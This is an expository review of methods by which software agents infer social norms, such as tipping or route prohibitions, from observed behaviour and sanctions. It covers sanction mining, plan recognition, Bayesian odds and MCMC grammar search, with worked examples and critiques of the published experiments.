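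The most informative experiment varied the window size. For each size, the group ran an agent's inference 20 times and recorded how often tipping was the only candidate.

| Window size | Runs in which tipping was the sole candidate | Average candidates per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 5% | about 4 |
| 2 events | 30% | more than 2 |
| 3 events | 55% | fewer than 2 |
| 5 events | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one event, tipping was among several candidates in another 65% of runs, and in the remaining 30% the agent either missed it or found nothing. The agent usually included tipping among its candidates but could seldom single it out without help.

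Examining more events leaves fewer candidates, because a single event gives little information about where an action is missing. An agent that knows only that "pay" came before the sanction has to consider everything that other customers did around the time they paid. If it knows the whole visit up to the sanction, it can limit the comparison to unsanctioned visits that otherwise match, and identify the tip as the difference.

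Widening the window from five actions to ten brought no further gain, because a customer in this simulation does at most five things before a sanction: arrive, order, eat, pay and depart. The best window size therefore depended on the length of this sequence, which a newcomer wouldn't know. A restaurant visit also has a clear beginning and end. In a park, where agents wander indefinitely, a wider window would include more offences that the punisher was slow to notice, but also more unrelated actions, such as eating and moving.

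These percentages come from only 20 runs, so 5% is one run and 85% is 17. If the runs were independent, 17 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. A single agent's repeated inferences in a single simulation are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The rise from one event to five is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures might not hold in a second restaurant.

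Another experiment varied the two thresholds and counted the candidates:

| First threshold (before sanctions) | Second threshold (unsanctioned episodes) | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9 |
| 100% | 50% | 35 |
| 50% | 100% | 37 |
| 50% | 50% | 57 |

The observer has to ask another agent about each candidate, so at the loosest setting it might have to ask 57 questions to find one norm. If just one candidate expresses the norm, precision is 11% at the strictest setting and under 2% at the loosest. These figures are slightly too low, since "pay, tip" and "pay, tip, depart" are both versions of the tipping norm. Even the strictest setting left nine candidates, far more than the one to four in the window experiment, so the number of false positives depends heavily on settings other than the thresholds.

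The group recommends starting with high thresholds and lowering them if no norm turns up. When enforcement is patchy, however, a high second threshold hides the true norm, as the calculation above shows. The observer has to choose between missing norms and asking many questions, without knowing in advance which problem it has.

An agent could also adjust the length of the history it kept. It started at 25, added five each time it failed to find a norm, up to a maximum of 50, and cut back when it succeeded. An agent with a fixed history length of five needed 99 inference runs to find the tipping norm, while one that could lengthen its history needed 28. Adapting made little difference when the fixed history was already long, so the result mostly shows that a length of five is too short to cover a restaurant visit and what follows it.

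The algorithm returns the order of events along with the norm, which the group presents as a bonus. With a window of three, the agent identified "eat, pay, tip, depart" as the protocol in about 88% of cases. But the output does not distinguish norms from ordinary steps in the protocol. The group notes that paying after eating is part of the protocol, although the algorithm could report it as a separate norm. The method also cannot identify how much to tip. Agents learn only that a tip is required, whether they have watched customers leave 10% or 20%.

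### Combining the two searches

A sanction doesn't show whether the offence was an act or an omission. An observer in an unfamiliar society has to consider both, and each algorithm will produce candidate norms even from sanctions for the other kind of offence. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests, as future work, looking for obligations before prohibitions, so that an agent that has already explained the shouting by the missing tip does not also suspect a ban on paying.

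Looking for obligations before prohibitions would help in the restaurant but might mislead an observer in the park. Agents there that eat and then move on without littering go unpunished. The observer could conclude that visitors must move after eating, take this to explain the sanctions, and never suspect that littering is prohibited.

Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2013), in *Obligation and Prohibition Norms Mining Algorithm for normative multi-agent systems*, proposed a single algorithm for both types of norm. The paper belongs to a series about a visitor agent that has to learn its hosts' norms. The series differs from the Otago work mainly in the evidence available to the observer. In Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2012), *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems*, the visitor can use the host system's log file, its own interactions with local agents, and its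 observations of them, depending on which are available.

A log file would solve several of the problems above. It covers all agents, not just those within sight, and can go back much further than 20 time steps. A long record is especially useful for delayed punishments. The Otago group gives the example of a speeding ticket that arrives two days after the offence, when the observer has forgotten the speeding. Their observer could save space by recording only key events, but it would have to know which events were key. With a log, it could search the whole two days, although many unrelated events would lie between the offence and the fine. A log of public events would not help with punishments internal to another agent, such as an unexpressed loss of trust in the offender.

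The log is hard to get, because an open society has little reason to show its records to a stranger and security rules may forbid it. Without the log, the visiting agent has to rely on talking to other agents and watching them, much like the Otago observer.

*Potential norms detection in social agent societies* (Mahmoud, Mustapha and colleagues, 2013) described an algorithm for mining "potential norms", its term for candidate norms. In *Building norms-adaptable agents from Potential Norms Detection Technique (PNDT)* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2013), detection is part of a larger cycle in which the agent verifies the potential norms and then updates its beliefs. The agent revises its norms according to conditions in its local environment and how much it reflects on its own behaviour, so it doesn't have to reconsider every norm all the time. The group tested the technique on one typical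 scenario, which can show that the parts work together but gives no error rate to compare with the restaurant figures.

Alrawagfeh, Brown and Mata-Montero (2012), in *Norms of Behaviour and Their Identification and Verification in Open Multi-Agent Societies*, give verification as much weight as identification. Their approach depends on another agent that can confirm or reject a candidate norm. In an open society, the lack of a shared ontology can again cause problems at this last step, because an agent that represents obligations differently will not understand a question about whether "pay, tip, depart" is a norm.

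Alrawagfeh's group also lets an agent class an action as unknown until it has evidence that the action is prohibited, obligatory or permitted. The group rejected the common assumption that an action is permitted unless the agent has identified a prohibition, and that an omission is permitted unless the agent has identified an obligation.

### When everyone complies

The distinction between permitted and unknown matters most in a society that keeps its norms well. Suppose the observer remembers n visits to the restaurant, a share v of customers fail to tip, and waiters punish a share q of those. The chance that its memory contains at least one sanction is

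1 − (1 − vq)ⁿ.

With 20 remembered visits and waiters who punish half of all offenders, the chance of seeing at least one sanction is over 99% if customers fail to tip as often as in the simulation (21 in 46). It drops to 18% if only 2% fail to tip. If everyone tips, the chance is zero, and the algorithm returns no candidates because it has no sanctioned episodes to mine. The observer should then class leaving without a tip as unknown rather than permitted. A longer memory or a complete log file raises n, but this helps only if customers sometimes break the norm (v > 0).

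Prohibition mining finds nothing without sanctions, and it is unreliable when there are only a few, because its thresholds are percentages with no minimum number of sanctions. If the observer has seen just one sanction, every event and sequence in the episode before it scores 100%. An episode of three different events yields six candidates (three single events, two adjacent pairs and the whole sequence), and no threshold can reduce them. Well-kept norms produce few sanctions, so the evidence about what those sanctions were for is weakest for these norms.

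Obligation mining handles a lone offender better. If everyone else in the restaurant tips, all the unsanctioned customers who paid also tipped, so one shout at the non-tipper is enough to make tipping a candidate norm. But this method too fails at the other extreme, when nobody tips, because the observer sees plenty of shouting but no example of what the waiters want.

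## Combining agents' plans with sanctions in a probability estimate

Sanction mining cannot identify norms in a society where everyone complies, because there are no sanctions to observe. Oren and Meneguzzi designed their method for this case. Their observer infers an agent's goal, lists the other ways the agent could have achieved it, and looks for places or actions that agents consistently avoid.

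Their example is a trip from Aberdeen to Paris under a norm that prohibits travellers from passing through London. Suppose there are four equally good routes (the routes are invented):

- Aberdeen, London, Paris
- Aberdeen, Manchester, London, Paris
- Aberdeen, Amsterdam, Paris
- Aberdeen, Dublin, Paris

If many travellers all go via Amsterdam or Dublin, an observer who knows all four routes can start to suspect that a norm forbids going via London, even though nobody has gone that way or been sanctioned.

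### Inferring norms from the routes not taken

The observer needs a planner and a plan recogniser. Both use a plan library, a set of recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. "Travel to Paris" might break down into "fly" or "take the train", and "fly" into buying a ticket, getting to the airport and boarding. The planner starts from a task and uses the recipes to list every way of carrying it out. The plan recogniser starts from the observed actions and works back up to the task they belong to, much as a parser works out the structure of a sentence from its words.

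The basic algorithm keeps a list of possible obligations, which starts out full, and a list of possible prohibitions, which starts out empty. Each norm applies within a particular task, such as travelling from Aberdeen to Paris. For every trip it sees, the observer:

1. identifies the plan that the agent carried out;
2. deletes any obligation for that task which the plan did not fulfil;
3. clears everything in the plan of being prohibited;
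4. lists the alternative plans with the same start and goal, and treats whatever they include and the actual plan does not as possibly prohibited, unless it has already been cleared.

Suppose the first traveller goes via Amsterdam. Amsterdam might now be obligatory, and London, Manchester and Dublin might all be prohibited. The second traveller goes via Dublin, which removes both the possible obligation to visit Amsterdam and the possible prohibition on Dublin. After two trips, only London and Manchester might still be prohibited.

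The prohibition on Manchester is a false positive, but a harmless one, since the only way on from Manchester leads through London. Oren and Meneguzzi describe a similar case, in which real prohibitions cut off every path to a state and the algorithm reports that state as prohibited too. The remaining obligations are also harmless. The algorithm reports visits to Aberdeen and Paris as obligatory because every trip starts in one and ends in the other. Oren and Meneguzzi planned to filter out such obligations, where agents have no alternative.

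The paper reports few results. In unpublished work, the researchers had agents drive around a multi-lane road network with norms about which places to visit or avoid and which manoeuvres, such as left turns, not to make. When every agent complied, the observer identified the prohibited and obligatory states and tasks, though it also returned many false obligations when it had seen only a few trips. These tests used an early version of the paper's algorithm that evaluated whole plans and ignored the task within which a norm applies.

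### Why one violation is enough to hide a norm

If a single traveller breaks the norm and goes through London, step 3 rules out a prohibition on London, and no later step can reconsider it. The same problem applies to obligations. If travellers had to stop in Amsterdam, one trip via Dublin instead would permanently rule out that obligation.

More observation therefore makes the problem worse. If 1% of trips go through London, the chance that the observer has seen at least one of them is 63% after 100 trips and over 99% after 500.

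An error by the observer does the same damage as a violation by an agent. Lazzarin (2013) measured this damage in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, a master's thesis that Oren supervised. In a network of 16 junctions and 30 one-way roads, the program prohibited five roads at random. Three agents then made 400 moves in all without using a prohibited road, and Lazzarin repeated this 40 times. The observer did not always see every move.

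| How often the observer saw each agent | Prohibited roads found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Every move | almost always 5 |
| Every second move | about 3.7 on average |
| Every third move | about 1.4 on average |
| Every fourth move | mostly 0 or 1 |

When the observer misses some of a car's moves, it has to guess the route. Suppose it sees a car at junction 9 and then, two moves later, at junction 11. The car could have gone through junction 10 or junction 13, and the recogniser picks one at random. If the road from 9 to 13 is prohibited and the recogniser picks junction 13, the observer permanently rules out a prohibition on that road. One wrong guess per road is enough to cause this error, and the observer makes many guesses over 400 moves. False positives, where the observer wrongly identified a road as prohibited, stayed rare throughout and were mostly roads that were not convenient for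 any car.

Lazzarin also ran a simple version of sanction mining on the same network and concluded that plan recognition was the better choice. The sanction miner made almost 11 mistakes per run, mostly by reporting permitted roads as prohibited. But Lazzarin tested each method in a society that suited it, with perfect compliance for plan recognition and frequent violations for sanction mining, so the thesis doesn't show how either method would perform in the other's conditions.

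### Counting for and against

Oren and Meneguzzi extended the algorithm to cope with violations by keeping two counters for each possible norm, one for trips that are evidence for it and one for trips that are evidence against it. The algorithm accepts the norm if the ratio of the first counter to the second exceeds a threshold. If 95 travellers avoid London and five go through it, the ratio for the prohibition is at least 19 to 1, so a few violations should no longer matter.

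The pseudocode, as printed, does not achieve this. It raises the count in favour of an obligation whenever an agent visits a place, but never raises the count against one, so it treats any place that anyone has visited as obligatory. After one trip through London, the algorithm would list London as both obligatory (someone went there) and prohibited (most people avoid it). A final check would then delete both norms because they contradict each other, so a single violation would still hide the prohibition. This looks like an oversight, and the natural fix is to count a trip against an obligation whenever the agent could have visited a place but didn't.

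A second problem remains after this repair, because a fixed threshold ignores how many alternatives there were, and the amount of avoidance that should arouse suspicion depends on that number. If there is no norm and travellers choose evenly among the four routes, three out of four will avoid Dublin, a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of a prohibition that doesn't exist. With ten routes, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

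The counters also take up a lot of memory, because the observer needs a pair for every possible norm, even those it has seen no evidence for. A map of 1,000 places has 999,000 possible trips, each with 1,000 places that could be obligatory or prohibited, so norms about being in a particular place during a particular trip would alone need about two billion pairs. Norms about subtasks would add more. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest compressing the table, for example by storing only the entries that have changed. In later joint work with the Otago researchers, however, they called the extension too memory-intensive for any domain of reasonable size.

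### Six kinds of norm on a map

The joint method, which Cranefield and colleagues published in full in 2016, still compares an agent's route with its alternatives and adds sanctions as a second source of evidence. It replaces counters and thresholds with the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms.

The observer watches agents move around a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Nodes stand for states and edges for actions, so the same method could cover a transport network or the steps of a restaurant visit. Each observation is a path, with a mark wherever another agent signalled displeasure. The candidates come in six types, three obligations and three prohibitions:

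| Norm | Example on the Paris map | When a traveller breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Every trip must include Amsterdam | At the end of a trip that left out Amsterdam |
| never(n) | No trip may include London | On each arrival in London |
| next(c, n) | From Aberdeen, go straight to Dublin | On going anywhere else from Aberdeen |
| not next(c, n) | From Manchester, do not go straight to London | On making that move |
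| eventually(c, n) | After Manchester, visit Dublin at some point | At the end of a trip that did not do so |
| never(c, n) | After Manchester, stay out of London for good | On each later arrival in London |

Even this small language generates many candidate norms. A graph of 35 nodes, the size used in the experiments, has 70 candidates of the unconditional types and, if the two nodes must differ, 2,380 of the types "eventually(c, n)" and "never(c, n)". Each edge adds two more. The observer must list them all in advance, a restriction that *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* later removed.

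Cranefield and colleagues score each candidate as if it were the only norm in the society. They say their approach could extend to sets of norms but leave this to future work. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) used a similar approximation in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* because they found exact inference over sets of norms intractable in their much richer simulated world.

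### The likelihood of a sanction and the likelihood of a path

Both kinds of evidence enter the odds formula as likelihood ratios, which compare the candidate norm with there being no norms.

For sanctions, the observer uses three numbers. The probability that someone notices a violation is p_obs, and the probability that someone who notices it responds with a sanction is p_sanc. The probability of an unfair punishment at any step, out of malice or because of somebody's personal values, is p_pun. If a traveller has just broken the candidate norm, the probability of a signal is

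p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc.

If the traveller has not broken the norm, only an unfair punishment can produce a signal, so the probability of a signal is p_pun. With the paper's values (p_pun = 0.01, p_obs = p_sanc = 0.99), a signal occurs 98% of the time after a violation and 1% of the time after innocent behaviour.

For paths, the observer needs a model of how agents choose. In this model, an agent first lists all the plans that would achieve its goal. With probability c, the compliance rate, it discards the plans that would break the norm and picks one of the rest at random. Otherwise it picks at random from the full list. If k of the m possible plans comply with the norm, the probability of a given plan is

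- c/k + (1 − c)/m if the plan complies, and
- (1 − c)/m if it does not.

If there are no norms, the probability is 1/m. The full formula also allows some plans to be more likely than others, but the experiments treated them all as equally likely.

The formula solves the problem with the fixed threshold because it accounts for the number of alternatives. A compliant trip counts for more when the norm rules out more of the plans. If c is 99%, a compliant trip multiplies the odds by 1.33 when the norm rules out one plan in four, by 1.99 when it rules out two, and by 3.97 when it rules out three. If the norm rules out no plan for that trip, the odds don't change.

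The observer must know the goal and the available plans. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that it might infer these from public knowledge such as timetables or, failing that, assume that other agents are like itself. If the observer sees only a fragment of a trip, it can add up the probabilities of all the plans that contain the fragment, which is better than guessing one of them. But the fragment must have no gaps, so the published method does not cover the observer in Lazzarin's test, which saw only every second or third move, although the same summing could in principle be applied there.

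### A worked example

The candidate norm "no trip may include London" rules out two of the four routes to Paris. The table shows the factor by which each of three observations multiplies the norm's odds, first for an observer that assumes 99% compliance and then for one that assumes 70%.

| Observation | Factor from the signal | Factor from the plan (99%) | Total (99%) | Factor from the plan (70%) | Total (70%) |
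|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip avoids London, no signal | 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Trip through London, signal on arrival | 98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 29 |
| Trip through London, no signal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

A quarter of travellers would take the compliant route via Amsterdam if there were no norm, and nearly half would if there were a norm with 99% compliance (0.99/2 + 0.01/4 = 0.4975). Seeing someone take it therefore almost doubles the odds that the norm is in force. Ten such trips raise the paper's starting odds of 0.5 to nearly 500.

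In the middle row, a traveller arrives in London and somebody shouts, yet an observer that assumes 99% compliance learns practically nothing about whether the norm exists. The shout alone would multiply the odds of the norm by 98, but this observer also thinks that almost nobody would have gone to London if the norm existed. Without the norm, a quarter of travellers take this route and 1% of those are punished unfairly, which gives a probability of 0.25%. With the norm, 1% of travellers disregard it, a quarter of those take this route, and 98% of those are punished, which gives 0.245%. The two probabilities are almost equal because the paper sets the rates of unfair punishment and non-compliance to the same 1%.

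An observer that assumes 70% compliance finds the violation much less surprising. The shout keeps most of its weight as evidence, and the odds that the norm is in force rise by a factor of 29.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In a littering scenario in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after they saw somebody break it, and more likely again after they saw the offender punished.

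In the last row, a single unpunished trip through London cancels out about twelve compliant ones if the observer assumes 99% compliance. The effect is this large partly because the observer also assumes that enforcement is almost certain. If the observer expected only half of violations to be sanctioned, as in a restaurant with easy-going waiters, the absence of a sanction would halve the odds instead of dividing them by 50.

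When an action draws no sanction, that is evidence against a norm prohibiting it, but prohibition mining ignores this evidence. In the littering park, eating and littering both preceded every sanction, so the miner could not tell which was prohibited. Suppose that a visitor eats without being sanctioned, then drops a wrapper, and somebody shouts at once. The shout multiplies the odds of a ban on littering by 98, and the lack of a sanction after the meal divides the odds of a ban on eating by 50. This one episode therefore raises the odds of a littering ban, relative to those of an eating ban, by a factor of almost 5,000.

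However, the method assumes that a sanction comes immediately after the move that provoked it. If the punisher needs one more step to reach the litterer, the observer divides its estimate for the ban on littering by 50 and attributes the shout to whatever the litterer did next. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that delayed sanctions would need a more complex formula that considers every way of matching signals to earlier violations.

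### Why the assumed compliance rate matters so much

The observer is given the compliance rate at the start rather than learning it, and a wrong value can make the observer reject a norm that is in force.

Suppose the London norm exists and travellers deliberately follow it 70% of the time. The other 30% pick any of the four routes, and half of these happen to avoid London anyway, so only 15% of all trips go through it. In 20 trips, the observer sees 17 that comply and three that don't. Starting from odds of 0.5, it ends up with the following:

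| Evidence used | Odds if it assumes 99% compliance | Odds if it assumes 70% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 0.06 | 112 |
| Paths, and a sanction for each violation | about 57,000 | about 105 million |

Without sanctions, the observer that expects near-perfect compliance concludes that there is probably no norm. Three violations, which each multiply the odds by 0.01, outweigh 17 compliant trips, which each multiply them by 1.99, and more trips in the same proportions would lower the odds further. The observer with the correct rate becomes confident that the norm exists. Expecting near-perfect compliance is a milder form of the fault in Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm, which in effect assumes 100% compliance and so gives each violation a factor of zero.

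Sanctions help an observer who assumes too much compliance, because each shout cancels the evidence against the norm from the violation that provoked it. This works only if sanctions are visible and nearly certain to follow a violation. If the observer assumes too little compliance, compliant trips become weaker evidence for the norm. At an assumed rate of zero they provide no evidence, and the observer is back to relying on sanctions alone.

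A newcomer has no obvious way to measure the rate of violations beforehand, because it can't count violations until it knows the norm. It could treat the rate as a second unknown and average over the possible values, but the 2016 method uses a fixed number. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* still assumes that the observer knows, or has accurately estimated, the share of task executions that disregard the norm.

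### Experiments on a 35-node graph

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph of 35 nodes with seven norms. An agent that knew the norms generated the observations, choosing its plans as in the model above. The observer updated the odds of every candidate norm, treated a fixed number of the most probable ones as the society's norms, and planned its own trips accordingly. It always adopted that number, even if some of them were less likely than there being no norm at all. The researchers call this acting conservatively, since the agent may avoid things that are permitted.

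Precision and recall here are shares of plans, not of norms. Both rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that. In a further experiment with one to seven norms, results improved slightly with more norms but varied too much between runs to draw a conclusion.

They also ran the method with and without sanctions. At 1% violations, the signals made little difference. At 30%, they raised precision and lowered recall, which the researchers put down to unfair punishments that led the observer to rule out some harmless plans. (The paper's conclusion credits sanctions with improving recall instead, which does not fit this result.)

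"30% violations" means that agents disregarded the norms in 30% of their choices. As in the London example, some of these choices would have complied by chance. At "100% violations", agents ignored the norms and picked their routes at random, so only the sanctions carried information about the norms.

The main experiment compared the method with its two predecessors. These are the results after 20 observations, given as precision / recall:

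| Violations | Bayesian method | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The paper reports 50 repetitions per condition, but its averages are consistent with 20. The average precision of both older methods is always a multiple of 5%, with a spread that is possible only if each run scored 0 or 100%. If there were 20 runs, the 5% average for sanction mining at 30% violations represents one successful run.

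### How good is 60%?

The Bayesian method performs best by a wide margin, but its results are modest. Cranefield and colleagues report that it produces norm-compliant behaviour about 60% of the time. At 67% precision, about one plan in three breaks a real norm, so an agent using the method in a society that punishes 98% of violations would often be punished.

It is also unclear how much of the 60% comes from learning. An agent that knew nothing about norms would permit itself every plan, so its recall would be 100% and its precision would equal the share of all plans that comply. That share is 50% in the London example, but the paper doesn't give it for its graph. At 1% violations, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after 20, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. From the extra observations, the observer mostly learned which plans it had been wrong to avoid. Precision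 rose substantially only at 30% violations, from 40% to 67%, and at 100%, from 35% to 57%.

One likely reason for the plateau is that many norms affect few trips. A norm about what to do after a particular node affects only trips that might pass through that node. The norm's odds stay at their starting value until the observer sees such a trip, and 20 trips leave much of a 35-node graph unexplored.

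Cranefield and colleagues had reported better results in a 2015 extended abstract. At low levels of violation, their agents complied at least 70% of the time in societies with many norms and up to 99% in societies with few. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.95, on a graph with almost 2,000 possible norms. The 2016 figures after 20 observations work out at F1 scores of about 0.77 for 1% violations and 0.75 for 30%. Cranefield repeats the range of 70% to 99% in a recorded talk, *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*. The scenarios differed, and the earlier experiments used the top ten norms where the later comparison used the top 18, but nobody has explained the gap. The 2016 paper is the safer guide because it is the fuller account and gives lower figures.

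### Was the comparison fair?

A score of 0% probably means that the agent doesn't travel, rather than that it breaks the norms on every trip. According to Cranefield and colleagues, the older methods constrained the agent so tightly that it rejected plans that complied with the norms. If the inferred norms rule out every plan, the agent has no compliant plans to count, and the experiment evidently scored this as zero.

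The researchers attribute the failure to the older methods inferring many more norms than their Bayesian method. Plan recognition did infer more, returning between 25 and 30. But sanction mining returned between 6 and 17 on average, fewer than the Bayesian method's 18, so the number of norms can't fully explain its failure. What the norms prohibited must have mattered more. Sanction mining tends to prohibit whatever commonly precedes a sanction, and on a graph this includes nodes that many norm-compliant trips have to pass through. That would also explain why it did worst when violations were frequent, even though it depends on violations, since more sanctions cause it to link more permitted nodes to sanctions.

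The zeros for plan recognition are weaker evidence against the idea. At a 1% violation rate, its precision was already zero after five observations. In most runs the observer would not have seen a violation by then, so violations cannot explain the failure. The comparison used the counting version with a threshold of 0.5, so a place counts as prohibited if agents pass it up more than half as often as they visit it. With four equal routes and no norms, Dublin scores 3. A threshold this low would mark most of the map as prohibited, and a different one might have done much better. In Lazzarin's test, the basic algorithm found nearly every prohibited road when it was given every move of compliant agents, though the network was smaller and the observation period longer.

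The choice of norm language also favoured the Bayesian method, because all seven real norms belonged to the six types in its list of candidates. The older methods describe norms differently, as sequences of events that precede sanctions or as states to visit or avoid within a task. Cranefield and colleagues admit that there may be a mismatch, but argue that the comparison remains valid because they measured behaviour and not the wording of norms. This only partly answers the objection, because a method whose language cannot express a norm at all is still at a disadvantage when behaviour is measured. For instance, a miner that looks for short runs of consecutive events would struggle with "after Manchester, stay out of London for good" if the traveller visits five other cities in between.

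Returning the top 18 norms also affects the result. There were only seven real norms, so precision could not have exceeded 7 out of 18, or 39%, if the study had counted norms instead of plans. The surplus norms lower the observer's recall somewhat by ruling out harmless plans, but they also make it more likely that the list includes the real norms. Even 18 places may not be enough, because norms that no observation can tell apart have the same odds and each take up a place. The paper does not explain the choice of 18. A newcomer would not know how many norms to expect, and this observer would have obeyed 18 even in a society without any.

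Another advantage for the Bayesian observer, probably the largest, was that the simulated agents chose their plans by the same procedure it used to calculate likelihoods. Cranefield and colleagues present that procedure as a simple abstraction and do not claim that real agents work that way. They set the assumed compliance rate equal to the true one in the 1% condition, and do not say whether they adjusted it in the others. None of the experiments tested an observer with a deliberately wrong model of the other agents, such as one that expected random choices from agents who always took the most efficient permitted route.

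## Searching for whole sets of rules

Scoring norms one at a time, as the 2016 Bayesian method does, goes wrong when one norm modifies another. Suppose a robot arm moves coloured blocks into three zones under two norms:

- After a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2.
- Square blocks may go into zone 3.

The permission is an exception to the obligation. If a red block goes into zone 1 and a square one then goes into zone 3, the robot has complied with both norms. But an observer that tests the obligation alone sees a violation. If it assumes that robots ignore the norms in 10% of tasks, it divides the odds of the obligation by ten. Testing the permission alone doesn't help either, because a permission with no other norm to override forbids nothing, so its odds never change. If the observer tests the two norms together, zones 2 and 3 are both allowed. The robot's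 choice then has a probability of 0.1/3 + 0.9/2, or 48%, compared with 33% if there are no norms, so the odds of the pair rise by a factor of 1.45.

Testing whole sets of norms is hard because each extra candidate doubles the number of possible sets, so 20 candidates form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets. The travel experiment of 2016 had 1,932 candidates, and an observer that knew exactly seven were in force would still have had about 2 × 10¹⁹ sets to compare. Conditional norms are harder still, because an obligation may depend on the last move, the last two or the last ten, which leaves no complete list of candidates to start from.

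### A grammar that generates norms

Cranefield and Dhiman, in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. To generate a norm, a program begins with a start symbol and keeps applying rules, chosen at random according to their probabilities, until nothing is left to rewrite. Their grammar produces "no norm" half the time. Otherwise it produces an obligation or a prohibition, sometimes with a permission that makes an exception to it. Obligations can have conditions of any length, so the grammar can generate infinitely many norms.

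The grammar also supplies the prior, since the probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of the grammar rules that generate it. For example, a much simpler grammar, with invented probabilities, might produce a prohibition of the form "do not put [colour] [shape] blocks in zone [number]" half the time. Colour and shape are each "any" with probability 0.4 or one of three specific values with probability 0.2 each, and the three zones are equally likely.

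- "No blocks in zone 3" has a prior of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 2.7%.
- "No red square blocks in zone 3" has a prior of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.7%.

Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar similarly favours general norms over specific ones and short conditions over long ones. It also penalises redundant norms. For example, a permission to put green triangles in zone 1 has no effect if the obligation it accompanies never applied to green triangles. An expression with the permission fits any behaviour exactly as well as the one without it, but has a lower prior because it takes more grammar rules to generate.

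The observer calculates the likelihood from the robot's moves, without considering sanctions. It goes through the blocks in the order the robot moved them and counts the zones that the norms left open for each. A move to one of k open zones has a probability of 1/k, and a move to a closed zone has a probability of zero. The observer multiplies these probabilities together, then allows for the share of tasks in which the robot disregards the norms, as in the 2016 method.

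### One step of the search

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores a set of candidates that is too large to list. A program moves randomly from candidate to candidate, with each step depending only on the current one, and treats the candidates it visits as a random sample. The rules for moving ensure that, in the long run, the program visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability (its probability given the observations).

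Cranefield and Dhiman adapted a 2019 method by Saad and colleagues for writing probabilistic programs automatically. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a part of the current expression N at random.
2. Use the grammar to generate a replacement for that part, which gives a new expression N′.
3. Calculate r = [p(D | N′) / p(D | N)] × [size of N / size of N′], where D is the observed behaviour and size is the number of parts.
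4. Move to N′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more. Otherwise stay at N and count it again.

The prior does not appear in r because the grammar already proposes likely replacements more often than unlikely ones.

Suppose the observer has seen a fully compliant robot place ten blocks, all of them in zones 1 and 2. Four were red, and one of those was square. The walk is currently at "no red square blocks in zone 3", and the proposed step replaces "square" with "any". The old norm bars only the red square block from zone 3, while the new one bars all four red blocks. The observed placement of each of the other three red blocks therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so r = (3/2)³, or about 3.4, and the walk moves to "no red blocks in zone 3". If a later step proposes going back, r is about 0.3, so the walk usually stays. Overall, it spends 6.75 times as long at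 the general norm as at the specific one, with a factor of 3.375 coming from the evidence and a factor of two from the prior.

A proposal to change "zone 3" to "zone 1" would fail if any red block had gone into zone 1, because the new norm would have a likelihood of zero. If the observer allowed for some non-compliance, the norm would have a small likelihood instead.

A norm that has no bearing on the task, such as one about blocks that the robot never handles, can have a high prior because it is short. The researchers therefore made the program cut an expression's prior to a tenth if the expression explains the behaviour no better than "no norm" does.

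### What the robot experiments found

In the main test, a simulated robot cleared five blocks from a region, in any order, under the two norms given at the start of this section. The researchers varied the share of tasks in which the robot disregarded the norms from 0% to 55%, and ran three trials at each rate. For each trial, they ran ten random walks of 4,800 steps and discarded the first half of each walk.

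When the robot ignored the norms in up to about 25% of tasks, the expression with the highest posterior probability was the true one or an equivalent. At higher rates, "no norm" sometimes scored higher than the true expression. A longer search would not have helped in those cases, because the evidence favoured the wrong answer.

The researchers also let an agent act on the expression that the walks had visited most often, and measured precision and recall by behaviour, as shares of task executions rather than of norms:

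| Tasks in which the robot disregarded the norms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 97% |
| 20% | 98% | 98% |
| 35% | 77% | 88% |
| 55% | 82% | 94% |

The 98% scores are probably as good as perfect. Five blocks can be placed in three zones in 29,160 ways, counting each order separately, and the 100,000 random executions the researchers used to estimate the scores would miss about 3% of those ways.

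The scores in the bottom rows are less impressive than they look, because a robot that doesn't know this norm will usually comply with it anyway. If only one of the five blocks is red, a robot that knows no norms puts it in zone 1, with another block still to come, in 27% of tasks. It then puts the next block in a wrong zone at most two-thirds of the time, so at least 82% of its executions comply. With two red blocks, at least 64% comply. Precision of around 80% may therefore involve little or no learning.

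The random walks also failed a standard check, which compares the variation between walks from different starting points with the variation within each walk. The statistic used, R̂, should fall towards 1 as the walks settle down, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as they got longer. How often a walk visited a norm is therefore an unreliable guide to the norm's probability. Cranefield and Dhiman suggest using the walks to search for good candidates, then picking the one with the highest calculated posterior.

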